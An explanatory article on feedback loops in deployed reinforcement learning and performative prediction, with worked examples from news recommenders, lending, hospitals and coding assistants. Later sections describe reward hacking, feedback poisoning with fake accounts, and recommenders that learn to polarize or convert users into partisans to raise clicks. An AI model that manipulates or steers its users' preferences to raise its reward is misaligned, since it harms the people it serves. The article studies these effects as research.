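# Risks of reinforcement learning feedback loops in deployed systems

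## Systems that act on the world and learn from the result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts toward the actions that score well. Its best-known successes came in games. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that these programs had stopped learning before they competed.

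Some commercial systems keep learning after deployment (their release into real use) from how people respond to them. A news site picks the story at the top of its page, records whether the reader clicks, and adjusts its choices a few minutes later. A coding assistant learns from the suggestions that programmers accept or ignore. The repeated cycle of deploying a system, recording the responses and training the next version on them is a learning loop. The system's actions help determine what data it sees next, so a mistake can affect the data needed to correct it.

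### A news app that learns from clicks

A news app might choose either a politics story or a sports story for the single slot at the top of its screen each time a reader opens it. The *state* is the information the app has when it chooses, such as the reader's age group, the time of day and the stories the reader opened before. The *action* is the choice of politics or sports. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, such as "politics for adults, sports for teenagers". In a large service, the policy is usually a trained model that nobody could write out in a sentence.

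The *reward* is the number a system is trained to increase. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used a simple reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click on Yahoo's front page. A click is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something the publisher cares about but cannot measure directly, such as whether the reader found the story worth reading.

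One choice can affect later visits, so reinforcement learning usually judges a policy by its *discounted return*, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the present choice, r₂ is the reward from the next one, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an alarming politics story gets a click today but discourages the reader from clicking on the next two visits, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0. A quieter sports story gets no click today but one on each of the next two visits, giving 0, 1, 1. With γ at 0.9, the return is 1 for politics and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for sports. With γ at 0.5, the return for politics is still 1, but for sports it falls to 0.75. Sports is the better choice only when γ is above about 0.62, so an engineer can change which story the system favors by changing this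 one setting, even if readers behave the same way.

Many news recommenders ignore later rewards. Li and colleagues treat each visit as a *contextual bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, in which the system observes a context, chooses one option and receives a payoff. The model assumes that today's choice doesn't affect who visits tomorrow or what mood they are in. This assumption makes the mathematics far easier, but it may not hold for readers.

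### One update, step by step

Microsoft ran a system much like this app on the MSN homepage, for tens of millions of users. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes its loop as four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. A thousand hypothetical visits by teenagers to the two-story app can illustrate these steps.

**Explore.** The current policy favours politics for teenagers. If it showed them nothing else, the app could never discover that they prefer sports, because a reward arrives only for the story on the screen. So on 10% of visits the app ignores its policy and flips a coin. Teenagers then see politics 95% of the time and sports 5% of the time. (MSN was bolder and randomised a third of its choices.)

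In the logging step, the app records the state, the action, the probability of choosing that action, and eventually the reward for each visit. Clickbait draws fast clicks, so a system that trained on whatever rewards had arrived so far would favor clickbait. MSN's system therefore waited ten minutes before finalizing the reward for any choice. MSN's editors also sometimes locked breaking news in place, and a typical log would then record the editors' story with the probability of the story the policy had chosen.

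**Learn.** The thousand visits produce 950 showings of politics with 95 clicks, and 50 showings of sports with 10 clicks. On raw clicks politics wins easily. But the app showed politics nineteen times as often, so the training step divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. The estimated value of a policy is

V = (1/N) × the sum of r/p,

where N is the number of visits, r the reward and p the logged probability, and the sum covers only those visits on which the policy would have picked the story that the reader saw. "Always politics" scores (95 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10. "Always sports" scores (10 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.20. Training shifts toward sports, although ten clicks is thin evidence and a careful engineer would want more.

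**Deploy.** The new policy replaces the old one, which completes one *update*. MSN did this every five minutes. About 950 of the next thousand visits by teenagers will now show sports, so the new log will be very different from the old one even if teenagers' tastes haven't changed.

A week of sports stories might turn some readers into fans and bore others. Dividing by p corrects for the app's selection of stories, but not for how those stories changed readers' tastes. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that the estimates predict future performance only while the environment stays the same. They deal with this by retraining constantly.

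In a two-week test against the editors' own ordering, the system raised clicks, the measure it optimised, by more than 25% on one part of the page and by 5.3% on a busier part. Visits per user and session length held steady or improved, which is some evidence that the extra clicks did not leave readers worse off, but two weeks is a short time for reading habits to change.

### Fixed datasets and simulators

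Most machine learning is *supervised*, meaning that engineers train a model to reproduce the right answers attached to a set of examples. The label "dog" on a photograph marks "dog" as right and every other answer as wrong. But a click on a politics story doesn't show whether the sports story that the reader never saw would have been a better choice. The model's answers also don't change the photographs, whereas in reinforcement learning the distribution of observations changes with every action, as the control researcher Benjamin Recht wrote in a blog post, *Make It Happen* (2018). This is one source of *distribution change*, which is any shift in the situations, people or responses that a system meets, compared with those it trained on.

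A system in a simulator can act, see the consequences, and start over. A backgammon program that loses, for example, resets the board and plays again. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this "endless access to a simulator" with the much harder problem of learning on a live system, where "you get one go". If a headline leads readers to delete a news app, engineers cannot return those readers to their earlier state and try a different headline. Behdin and colleagues formalize this by defining the environment as a function of the entire history of actions and observations. Because that history only gets longer, the system can never face exactly the same situation twice.

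Simulated people are also poor copies of real ones. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in simulated programming environments and now also on live use, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor added live use because simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

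### Three kinds of feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy white paper that proposes public documentation for these systems, distinguishes three kinds of feedback.

In *control feedback*, a system's actions change its later inputs, but its rule for choosing actions stays the same. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the furnace on, then reads the new temperature and responds again. In the news app, a teenager opens two sports stories, the state now includes them, and the same frozen policy serves a third.

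*Behavioural feedback* changes the rule itself through trial and error. A smart thermostat might learn from past winters to heat more aggressively when it gets cold. The update that moved teenagers from politics to sports is another example.

*Exogenous feedback* occurs when the world outside the problem, as the designers defined it, adapts to the system. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) uses a news recommender as an example. Editors notice that a click-driven system is choosing among their stories and start writing headlines to suit it. The app treats the pool of stories as given, even though it now partly shapes that pool, and its reward doesn't measure the resulting harm.

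Whether an effect counts as control feedback or exogenous feedback depends on where the designers drew the system's boundary. If the app models how a reader's appetite for sports fades with each sports story, boredom is part of control feedback, and the system can learn to plan around it. The bandit version doesn't model boredom. Gilbert and colleagues observe that such simplified methods push the environment's dynamics into exogenous feedback, which engineers then patch with hand-made rules for variety and novelty. One benefit of the simplification is that the system also cannot plan to cause changes in its readers.

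### Recht's claim

In the same 2018 survey, Recht made the much broader claim that once a machine learning system is "in feedback with humans", "that system is a reinforcement learning system". On this view, a spam filter or a credit model is a reinforcement learning system, as the news app is, even if its developers don't call it one.

*How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), a blog post, describes a hypothetical company that trains a model to stop subscribers from cancelling. The model tunes the subject lines of emails, perhaps by adding emoji, to keep those who might leave. Some of the most loyal customers find this annoying and cancel, and their departures become part of the next model's training data. Even if no one at the company chose a reinforcement learning algorithm, the system still forms a reinforcement learning loop, with a policy, a metric to raise,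 and customer responses that feed into the next round of training.

Taken literally, though, the claim goes too far. A model that is never retrained may change its users a great deal, but it learns nothing from them; it has control feedback and no behavioural feedback. Retraining alone doesn't settle whether a system is doing reinforcement learning either. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many applications combined occasionally updated prediction models with hand-designed rules for acting on the predictions. Engineers decided when to retrain and could decide not to ship the result. The white paper's term for this strategic deployment of models by companies is "human-driven RL". *Three seasons of RL*, a later essay by Gilbert and a co-author, distinguishes reinforcement learning as a tool, as a metaphor for general intelligence, and as a framework for interpreting systems that may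 not use the tool at all. Recht's sentence makes sense if reinforcement learning is treated as a framework. It also depends on his definition of the field as the use of past data to improve the future manipulation of a dynamical system, which is broad enough to nearly include a marketing department working from a spreadsheet.

So the claim fits the company and its model together better than the model alone. This affects how widely research findings apply. Findings about data that shift in response to a system's actions apply to nearly any system that engineers retrain on data from its own users, while findings about a learner that exploits its score apply more strongly the more directly training optimizes that score.

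### How the loop closes in practice

Current systems differ most visibly in who or what updates them, and how often. In the fastest, software makes the updates almost continuously. In 2021 Lyft deployed an algorithm for matching drivers to riders that revised its estimates from live results, and Behdin and colleagues report that it added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next.

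Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. Speed matters because the training method needs responses to the current policy, so new data must be collected after each update. They illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the policy does best by showing one only when that chance exceeds 25%. After training with online RL, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

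Periodic retraining is the more common pattern. Behdin and colleagues say that most deployed reinforcement learning stays frozen until performance slips and someone retrains it. They argue for continuous learning and chose their success stories to support it, but they also quote Lyft's team on how hard it is to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers of language models train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. Researchers are trying to make language models learn from their deployment. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that deploys a model, collects its interactions, trains it on what can be extracted from them and deploys it again, in the expectation that better models will produce better experience to learn from.

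In the slowest loops, people do the optimising. A product team runs an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results, and keeps the version that scores better. Repeating this still drives a metric upward. People can also bias the tests. According to a second-hand account in the 2021 blog post, Facebook engineers stopped tests early when the winner seemed obvious, and so built their own hunches into the product. But a person can at least look at a winning version and refuse to ship it.

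A longer gap between updates gives the current policy more time to fill the next training set with data shaped by its own actions, but a shorter gap leaves people less time to check what the last update did.

### Reward hacking, gaming and feedback poisoning

Three problems in these loops differ in who acts and what they do, but they are easy to confuse because each can show up in the news app as a suspicious rise in clicks.

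*Reward hacking* occurs when the learner raises its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The app might learn to favour stories whose headlines withhold the one fact that readers want. People click, find nothing useful, and close the story within seconds. The clicks are genuine and no outsider has interfered, but the reward is flawed because a click does not show that a story was worth reading.

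People or firms are *gaming* a system when they change their behaviour to get a better result from it. For example, a publisher might rewrite an honest headline as a teaser so that the app will place it at the top. The publisher wants the placement and does not need to care what the app learns from it.

In *feedback poisoning*, someone deliberately gives the system misleading feedback to change the policy that the next update produces. For example, they might run a thousand fake teenage accounts that click on politics and never on sports. Unlike gaming, which can also affect a frozen policy, poisoning works only if somebody trains on the clicks. Real cases can involve both, as when a publisher buys fake clicks for its own stories and gets better placement by corrupting the training data.

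## How a system changes the data it learns from

When the news app starts showing its teenage readers sports instead of politics, its next log contains many more sports clicks. An engineer can't tell just by comparing this log with the previous one whether teenagers have lost interest in politics, because several different causes could produce similar logs.

When a news app's data shows a shift from politics to sports, readers' interests may have changed for reasons unrelated to the app, such as the start of a World Cup. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the aging of a hospital's patients as a medical example of such outside change in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, their survey of 84 works. It's also possible that only the data has changed, because the app now rarely shows politics. Or the app may have changed readers' interests, perhaps because a month of sports stories turned some of them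 into fans.

Retraining on fresh data works well when an outside event, such as a World Cup, changes what readers want. It does little about the missing clicks on politics stories, because the fresh data lack them too. If readers also change their behavior in response to the app, each retrained model leads to further changes, which may or may not die down.

### Options the system stops trying

Suppose 20% of teenagers would click on a sports story and 10% would click on a politics story. The app has an accurate estimate for politics but no data on sports. It shows sports to ten teenagers and none of them clicks, which happens about one time in nine. The app now estimates a 0% click rate for sports, so if it always picks the story with the higher estimate, it will never show sports again. Retraining every five minutes over millions of visits won't correct the estimate, because the app collects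 no new data on sports.

Overestimates correct themselves. If five of the first ten teenagers click on sports, the app estimates their click rate at 50% and shows sports constantly, so the estimate soon falls toward the true rate of 20%. A system that always picks the option with the highest estimate therefore corrects estimates that are too high, but not those so low that it stops picking a good option.

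The news app's coin flips guard against this. Dividing each reward by the probability that the system chose that action can't replace them, because an action with probability zero never appears in the log and so has no clicks to reweight.

Fybish and Susnjak point out that when a bank uses a model to decide whom to lend to, its later training data contains only the loans it approved. If the model wrongly rates self-employed applicants as bad risks, the bank turns them away and never learns whether they would have repaid. The bank can't detect the mistake from its accuracy figures either, because it can calculate them only for the people it accepted. It could approve some applicants at random to check the model, but this is expensive in lending because it means giving money to people whom the model expects to default.

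### A map from models to data

Missing outcomes would mislead a system even if people never reacted to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) supplied what has become the standard mathematics for cases where people do react. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes what it predicts. In the paper's main example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, traffic forecasts change traffic, and forecasts of where crime will occur change where the police patrol.

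Ordinary supervised learning assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with settings θ (theta) is in use. They then judge a model by its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the *loss*, a penalty for the model's error on one example. The settings θ appear twice in the formula because changing the model changes both its predictions and the people or events it has to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, conclude that a model can achieve low loss either by *learning*, which fits the model to the data as they are, or by *steering*, which shifts the data toward something easier to predict.

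The *sensitivity* of the map, written ε (epsilon), limits how strongly the data can react:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × |θ − θ′|

W is the earth mover's distance, the average distance data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, nobody reacts. If ε is 2, changing the model's settings by one unit can move the data by up to two.

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models when each is judged on the data it would produce.

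### When retraining settles

A video site might predict how many thousand views a new video will get and promote the video accordingly. Call the prediction θ, and suppose that views average 1 + e·θ. An unpromoted video gets a thousand views on average, and each additional thousand in the prediction brings e thousand more. The site penalizes squared error. On any fixed set of data, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, so retraining sets the next prediction to the current average:

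θ(t+1) = 1 + e·θ(t)

| e | Predictions, starting from 0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | settles at about 0.67 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, … | grows without limit |

The resting point is 1/(1 − e), where the prediction equals the average it causes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that point by e. This makes e the *loop gain*, the factor by which one pass through the loop scales a small disturbance. Retraining settles if and only if e is between −1 and 1 or the first prediction equals the resting point.

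Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where γ (gamma, here unrelated to the discount factor) measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and in the video example ε is simply the size of e, so the theorem gives back the rule that e must lie between −1 and 1.

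The theorem requires limited sensitivity, a smooth loss and a loss that curves everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is a straight line, so the best setting always lies at one end of the permitted range, and the retrained model jumps between −1 and 1 forever. This happens however weakly the data react to the model, so a small response from users does not by itself guarantee that retraining will settle.

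The distribution map also leaves out history, so the same model always produces the same data, whenever the company deploys it. Behdin and colleagues instead defined the environment by its entire history. The simpler assumption suits some settings better than others. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) expect traffic to adjust to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants might take years to work out how a new model treats them.

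In one extension in their survey, only part of the population responds in each round. If half responds in the video example, the loop gain becomes 0.5 + 0.5e. For e = −1.5, the gain is −0.25, so predictions that would have swung more widely each round now settle. For e = 1.5, it is 1.25, so the predictions still diverge, but more slowly. Other extensions, which researchers call performative reinforcement learning, replace the predictive model with a policy that acts over many steps.

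### Stable but not best

So far the stable prediction in the video example is also the optimal one. It matches average views exactly, and the scatter of individual videos around that average is the same whatever the site predicts. But promotion might also make views more erratic, with some promoted videos taking off and others sinking. Suppose that the variance grows by 0.25θ². With e = 0.5, the performative risk is

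PR(θ) = s² + 0.25θ² + (1 − 0.5θ)²

where s² is the variance without promotion, 0.25θ² is the scatter that promotion adds, and the last term is the squared gap between the prediction and average views. Multiplied out, this is s² + 1 − θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining still settles at 2, because each round fits the average of the latest data and takes their scatter as given.

When the site predicts 2 thousand views, the stable prediction, it is right on average, and the added scatter contributes 1 to the average squared error. When it predicts 1 thousand, the added scatter contributes only 0.25. Videos then average 1.5 thousand views, so the prediction is half a thousand too low, which contributes another 0.25. The total is 0.5, half the error of the stable prediction. But an engineer who saw that the predictions were too low would take this for a fault and retrain the model,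 and the predictions would start climbing back toward 2 thousand.

At 2, nothing in the data would prompt anyone to look for something better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A company can check whether a model is stable using data from that model alone, but to check whether it's optimal, the company would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

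The optimal model can also be more extreme than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose odds shift toward whatever the model predicts. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the model predicted 50%, and each further point in the prediction adds a tenth of a point to the true chance. The stable prediction is about 72.2%, which matches the true chance. The optimal prediction is 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. Overstating the odds makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the harm from the inaccurate prediction. A learner can benefit in this way from auto-induced distributional shift, a change that it causes in its own data.

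For some losses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ. Here L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit, ε measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the model, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. If people barely react to the model, retraining ends up close to the optimum. If they react strongly, the bound allows a large gap, and Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining can even converge on a stable model with the highest possible performative risk.

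### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Predictions are *self-fulfilling* if e is positive, because they move outcomes toward the predicted value, and *self-defeating* if e is negative, because they move outcomes away from it. With e = 0.9, the video site's prediction settles at 10 thousand views, which is perfectly accurate but ten times what the video would get without promotion.

In medicine, a forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the forecast looks correct. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which such self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions directly affected survival. A model that trains on the resulting records will rate similar patients as even less likely to live, and its measured accuracy may improve. Like the bank, the hospital never sees what would have happened otherwise,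 in this case if it had continued treatment.

House prices may be another case. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) mathematically models sellers who consult an algorithm's estimate, such as the one on the property site Zillow, when setting a price. Their sales then become the algorithm's training data. In the model, the algorithm comes to underestimate its own errors and sellers rely on it too much. Data from Zillow supported the model's components, but this is weaker evidence than observing the whole loop.

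Traffic predictions can be self-defeating. When a navigation service reports that a side road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) calls this a classic case and suggests estimating the effect's strength from the share of sampled drivers who changed route because of the prediction.

Some predictions are made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome. Hospitals, for example, use models to find patients who are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up with them. Suppose that a group of patients has a 40% risk of readmission without follow-up and a 20% risk with it, and that the hospital follows up whenever the predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, the hospital follows up, and the readmission rate in the new data is 20%. A model retrained on that data predicts 20%, so the hospital stops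 following up and readmissions return to 40%. No prediction stays accurate, because any prediction above 30% leads to follow-up that lowers the risk to 20%, while any other prediction leaves it at 40%.

### Morgenstern's objection

Long before machine learning, economists argued about whether predictions change the outcomes they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory could never make it possible to forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so undermine itself. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect the weather.

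In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, separately argued that a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction in advance. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if a forecast put the race at 50%, and each point above 50% in the forecast lowers the candidate's share by half a point because some supporters stay home. A forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 55%, and a forecast of 55% would lead to 57.5%. A forecast of 56.7% would be accurate, because the candidate would then get 56.7%.

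Such a number always exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, without sudden jumps. R(y) is the vote share that results when the forecaster publishes y. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. As y rises from 0 to 1, R(y) starts at or above y and ends at or below it. Because R(y) doesn't jump, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Mathematicians call that value a *fixed point*. A performatively stable model's settings are a fixed point in the same sense. The hospital's follow-up rule has no fixed point because the readmission rate jumps as the predicted risk crosses 30%.

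*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of the mathematics. One objection is that votes come in whole numbers, so the outcome can't vary continuously. This matters little in an electorate of millions, where a forecast that is right to within a few votes is accurate enough. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. But that is not much help to a forecaster who doesn't know how the public will react.

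*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further than the replies of 1954 and proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and computationally efficient, however the predictions influence the data. The proof defines accuracy as outcome indistinguishability, meaning that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones. This answers Morgenstern on whether social forecasting is possible, but Perdomo also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy is therefore a poor goal for a forecaster whose predictions have consequences, since a hospital's model can be accurate because the hospital lets patients die as predicted.

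### Measurements from real deployments

Researchers have rarely measured any of this in the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that only a small part of the literature includes real-world experiments. They know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data each one produced. Fybish and Susnjak find that researchers have demonstrated many proposed remedies only in theory or on synthetic data.

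It is hard to measure how people react to a deployed model. Each deployment shows their response to only one model, they may take years to respond, and deliberately deploying a range of models on loan applicants or patients may be expensive or unethical. So most experiments take an ordinary dataset and add an invented reaction. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, started from real credit records and assumed that applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines by a fixed formula. Such an experiment can test an algorithm, but it doesn't show how real applicants behave.

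The gap may be somewhat narrower than it appears in the surveys. Fybish and Susnjak searched for the phrase "performative prediction" and acknowledge that they only partly covered research that uses other terms. Other fields have measured such effects under different names, as in the resuscitation studies. Kehrenberg and colleagues also mention a few studies with real data, though not public datasets, on *outcome performativity*, the simpler case in which a prediction changes what happens to a person but not that person's recorded features.

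### Telling a response from ordinary drift

Engineers use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data stop resembling earlier data, but these don't show whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector designed to do so. It divides cases into bands by some feature, such as age, and gives every case in a band the same prediction, regardless of what the model would predict. Each time a set number of cases has passed, it swaps the predictions between neighboring bands. If predictions attract or repel people, the number of cases in each band should rise and fall with the swaps. Changes caused by an outside event, such as a World Cup, would be unlikely to follow that schedule.

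The detector worked on simulated data and on real datasets with artificial reactions added. When there was no reaction, it still raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the statistical threshold was 1%. It also requires a company to give some people predictions it knows to be wrong, which a hospital could hardly accept. A gentler method is a *hold-out set*, a group whose treatment ignores the model. Its outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, but if the model helps people, this group misses the benefit.

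Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for outcome performativity before training a model at all. It would be a mistake, they explain, to compare people whom a model rated high with people whom it rated low, because a good model separates people who already differ. Their method assigns predictions at random and then compares outcomes. If the outcome occurs in a share a of one group and a share b of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

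N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

By this calculation, detecting a difference between shares of 10% and 20% takes about 98 people per group, while detecting one between 10% and 11% takes about 7,200. Even with groups this large, the typical result only just reaches statistical significance, so about half of such tests would miss a real effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that some effects are too small to detect with any practical number of trials.

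They also tried the method on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treated position as the "prediction" and found an effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. Because position is only a stand-in for a prediction, this result is more a trial of the method than a finding about predictive models.

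The news app's coin flips already provide a test of this kind for single clicks. They can't show whether a month of sports has changed what readers like, because every reader gets nearly the same mix of stories. To test that, the publisher would have to assign each reader to one policy at random and keep them on it for months. Readers could still distort the results by discussing the news with one another.

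## When changing users raises the reward

If engineers train the news app only on the next click, it gets no reward for turning a teenager into a sports fan who clicks far more often. But if they train it on clicks over many visits, a policy that turns readers into sports fans can earn more reward than one that serves their existing interests, and training will shift the app toward that policy.

### How the horizon decides

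Suppose a reader clicks on 20% of ordinary stories and, at first, only 10% of angry partisan ones. After ten such partisan stories, the reader becomes a committed partisan and clicks on 40% of them. The *horizon* is the number of visits over which training adds up clicks.

| Horizon (visits) | Expected clicks, ordinary stories only | Expected clicks, partisan stories only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
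| 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 20 | 37 |

The partisan policy loses one click over the first ten visits and gains one for every five visits after that, so it gets more clicks overall only if the horizon is longer than 15 visits. If the visits never end and the training discounts later clicks, its total discounted reward is higher when the discount factor γ is above about 0.9.

Training tries variations on the app's policy and strengthens the ones that earn more clicks. If readers who happened to see a run of partisan stories clicked more later, training strengthens whatever produced that run. This can happen even if the app has no intention to change anyone and no concept of a partisan.

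Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the user is the optimal policy for any long enough horizon. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories matches that total after two steps and exceeds it from the third.

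A short horizon rules out slow strategies like these, but it doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. A system that counts only the next click will still choose clickbait, like the alarming politics story earlier, even if readers come to trust the app less. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Short-sighted learners that invested anyway

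Setting γ to 0, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward, does not always prevent slow manipulation, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that a learner causes in its own data. Such changes can be a system's purpose, as when a collision alarm prevents crashes, but they were concerned with learners that improve their scores by changing people when the designers meant them to predict people better. An incentive to do this can stay *hidden*, meaning that the learner behaves as if it were absent, until a change in the training method reveals it.

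In one of two very simple tests, called unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on code, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The learner fails if it accepts a larger error now to get this easier task later.

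The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting in any round raises that round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. A learner with a discount factor γ of 0 should therefore defect every time, which passes the test. It fails if it persistently cooperates, because it is then giving up immediate reward for later reward.

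Ordinary learners passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still short-sighted, but a habitual cooperator earns about 0 per round and a habitual defector about −0.5, so cooperators scored better and the selection step copied them. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection.

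Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method, failed the second test in three of five runs and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. If the learner tends to repeat its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates for the two actions can then end up about equal, although defecting earns more in any given round.

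A company could recreate this selection step without noticing. Suppose it runs several short-sighted versions of a news model for a month and keeps whichever got the most clicks. The monthly comparison then favors any version that happened to make its readers click more.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the one that cooperated. This reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

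It did not work well in their more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Showing simulated readers an article always raised their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. The simulation shows that two training methods with the same measure of success can change an audience by different amounts. It doesn't show that real readers drift this way, because the researchers built the readers' reactions into it.

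### Simulated readers and a penalty for changing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender designed to plan ahead. It gave each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this backlash on research on social media users but simplified it heavily.

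The trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying a user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists got articles that suited them, because no recommendation would change them in a way that raised the reward.

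A much cruder policy, which recommended sources at random ten times and then kept recommending the most-clicked one, earned a similar reward. Polarizing users therefore added little reward, yet training repeatedly led to policies that did so.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations never affected later preferences. This definition doesn't depend on the system's intentions.

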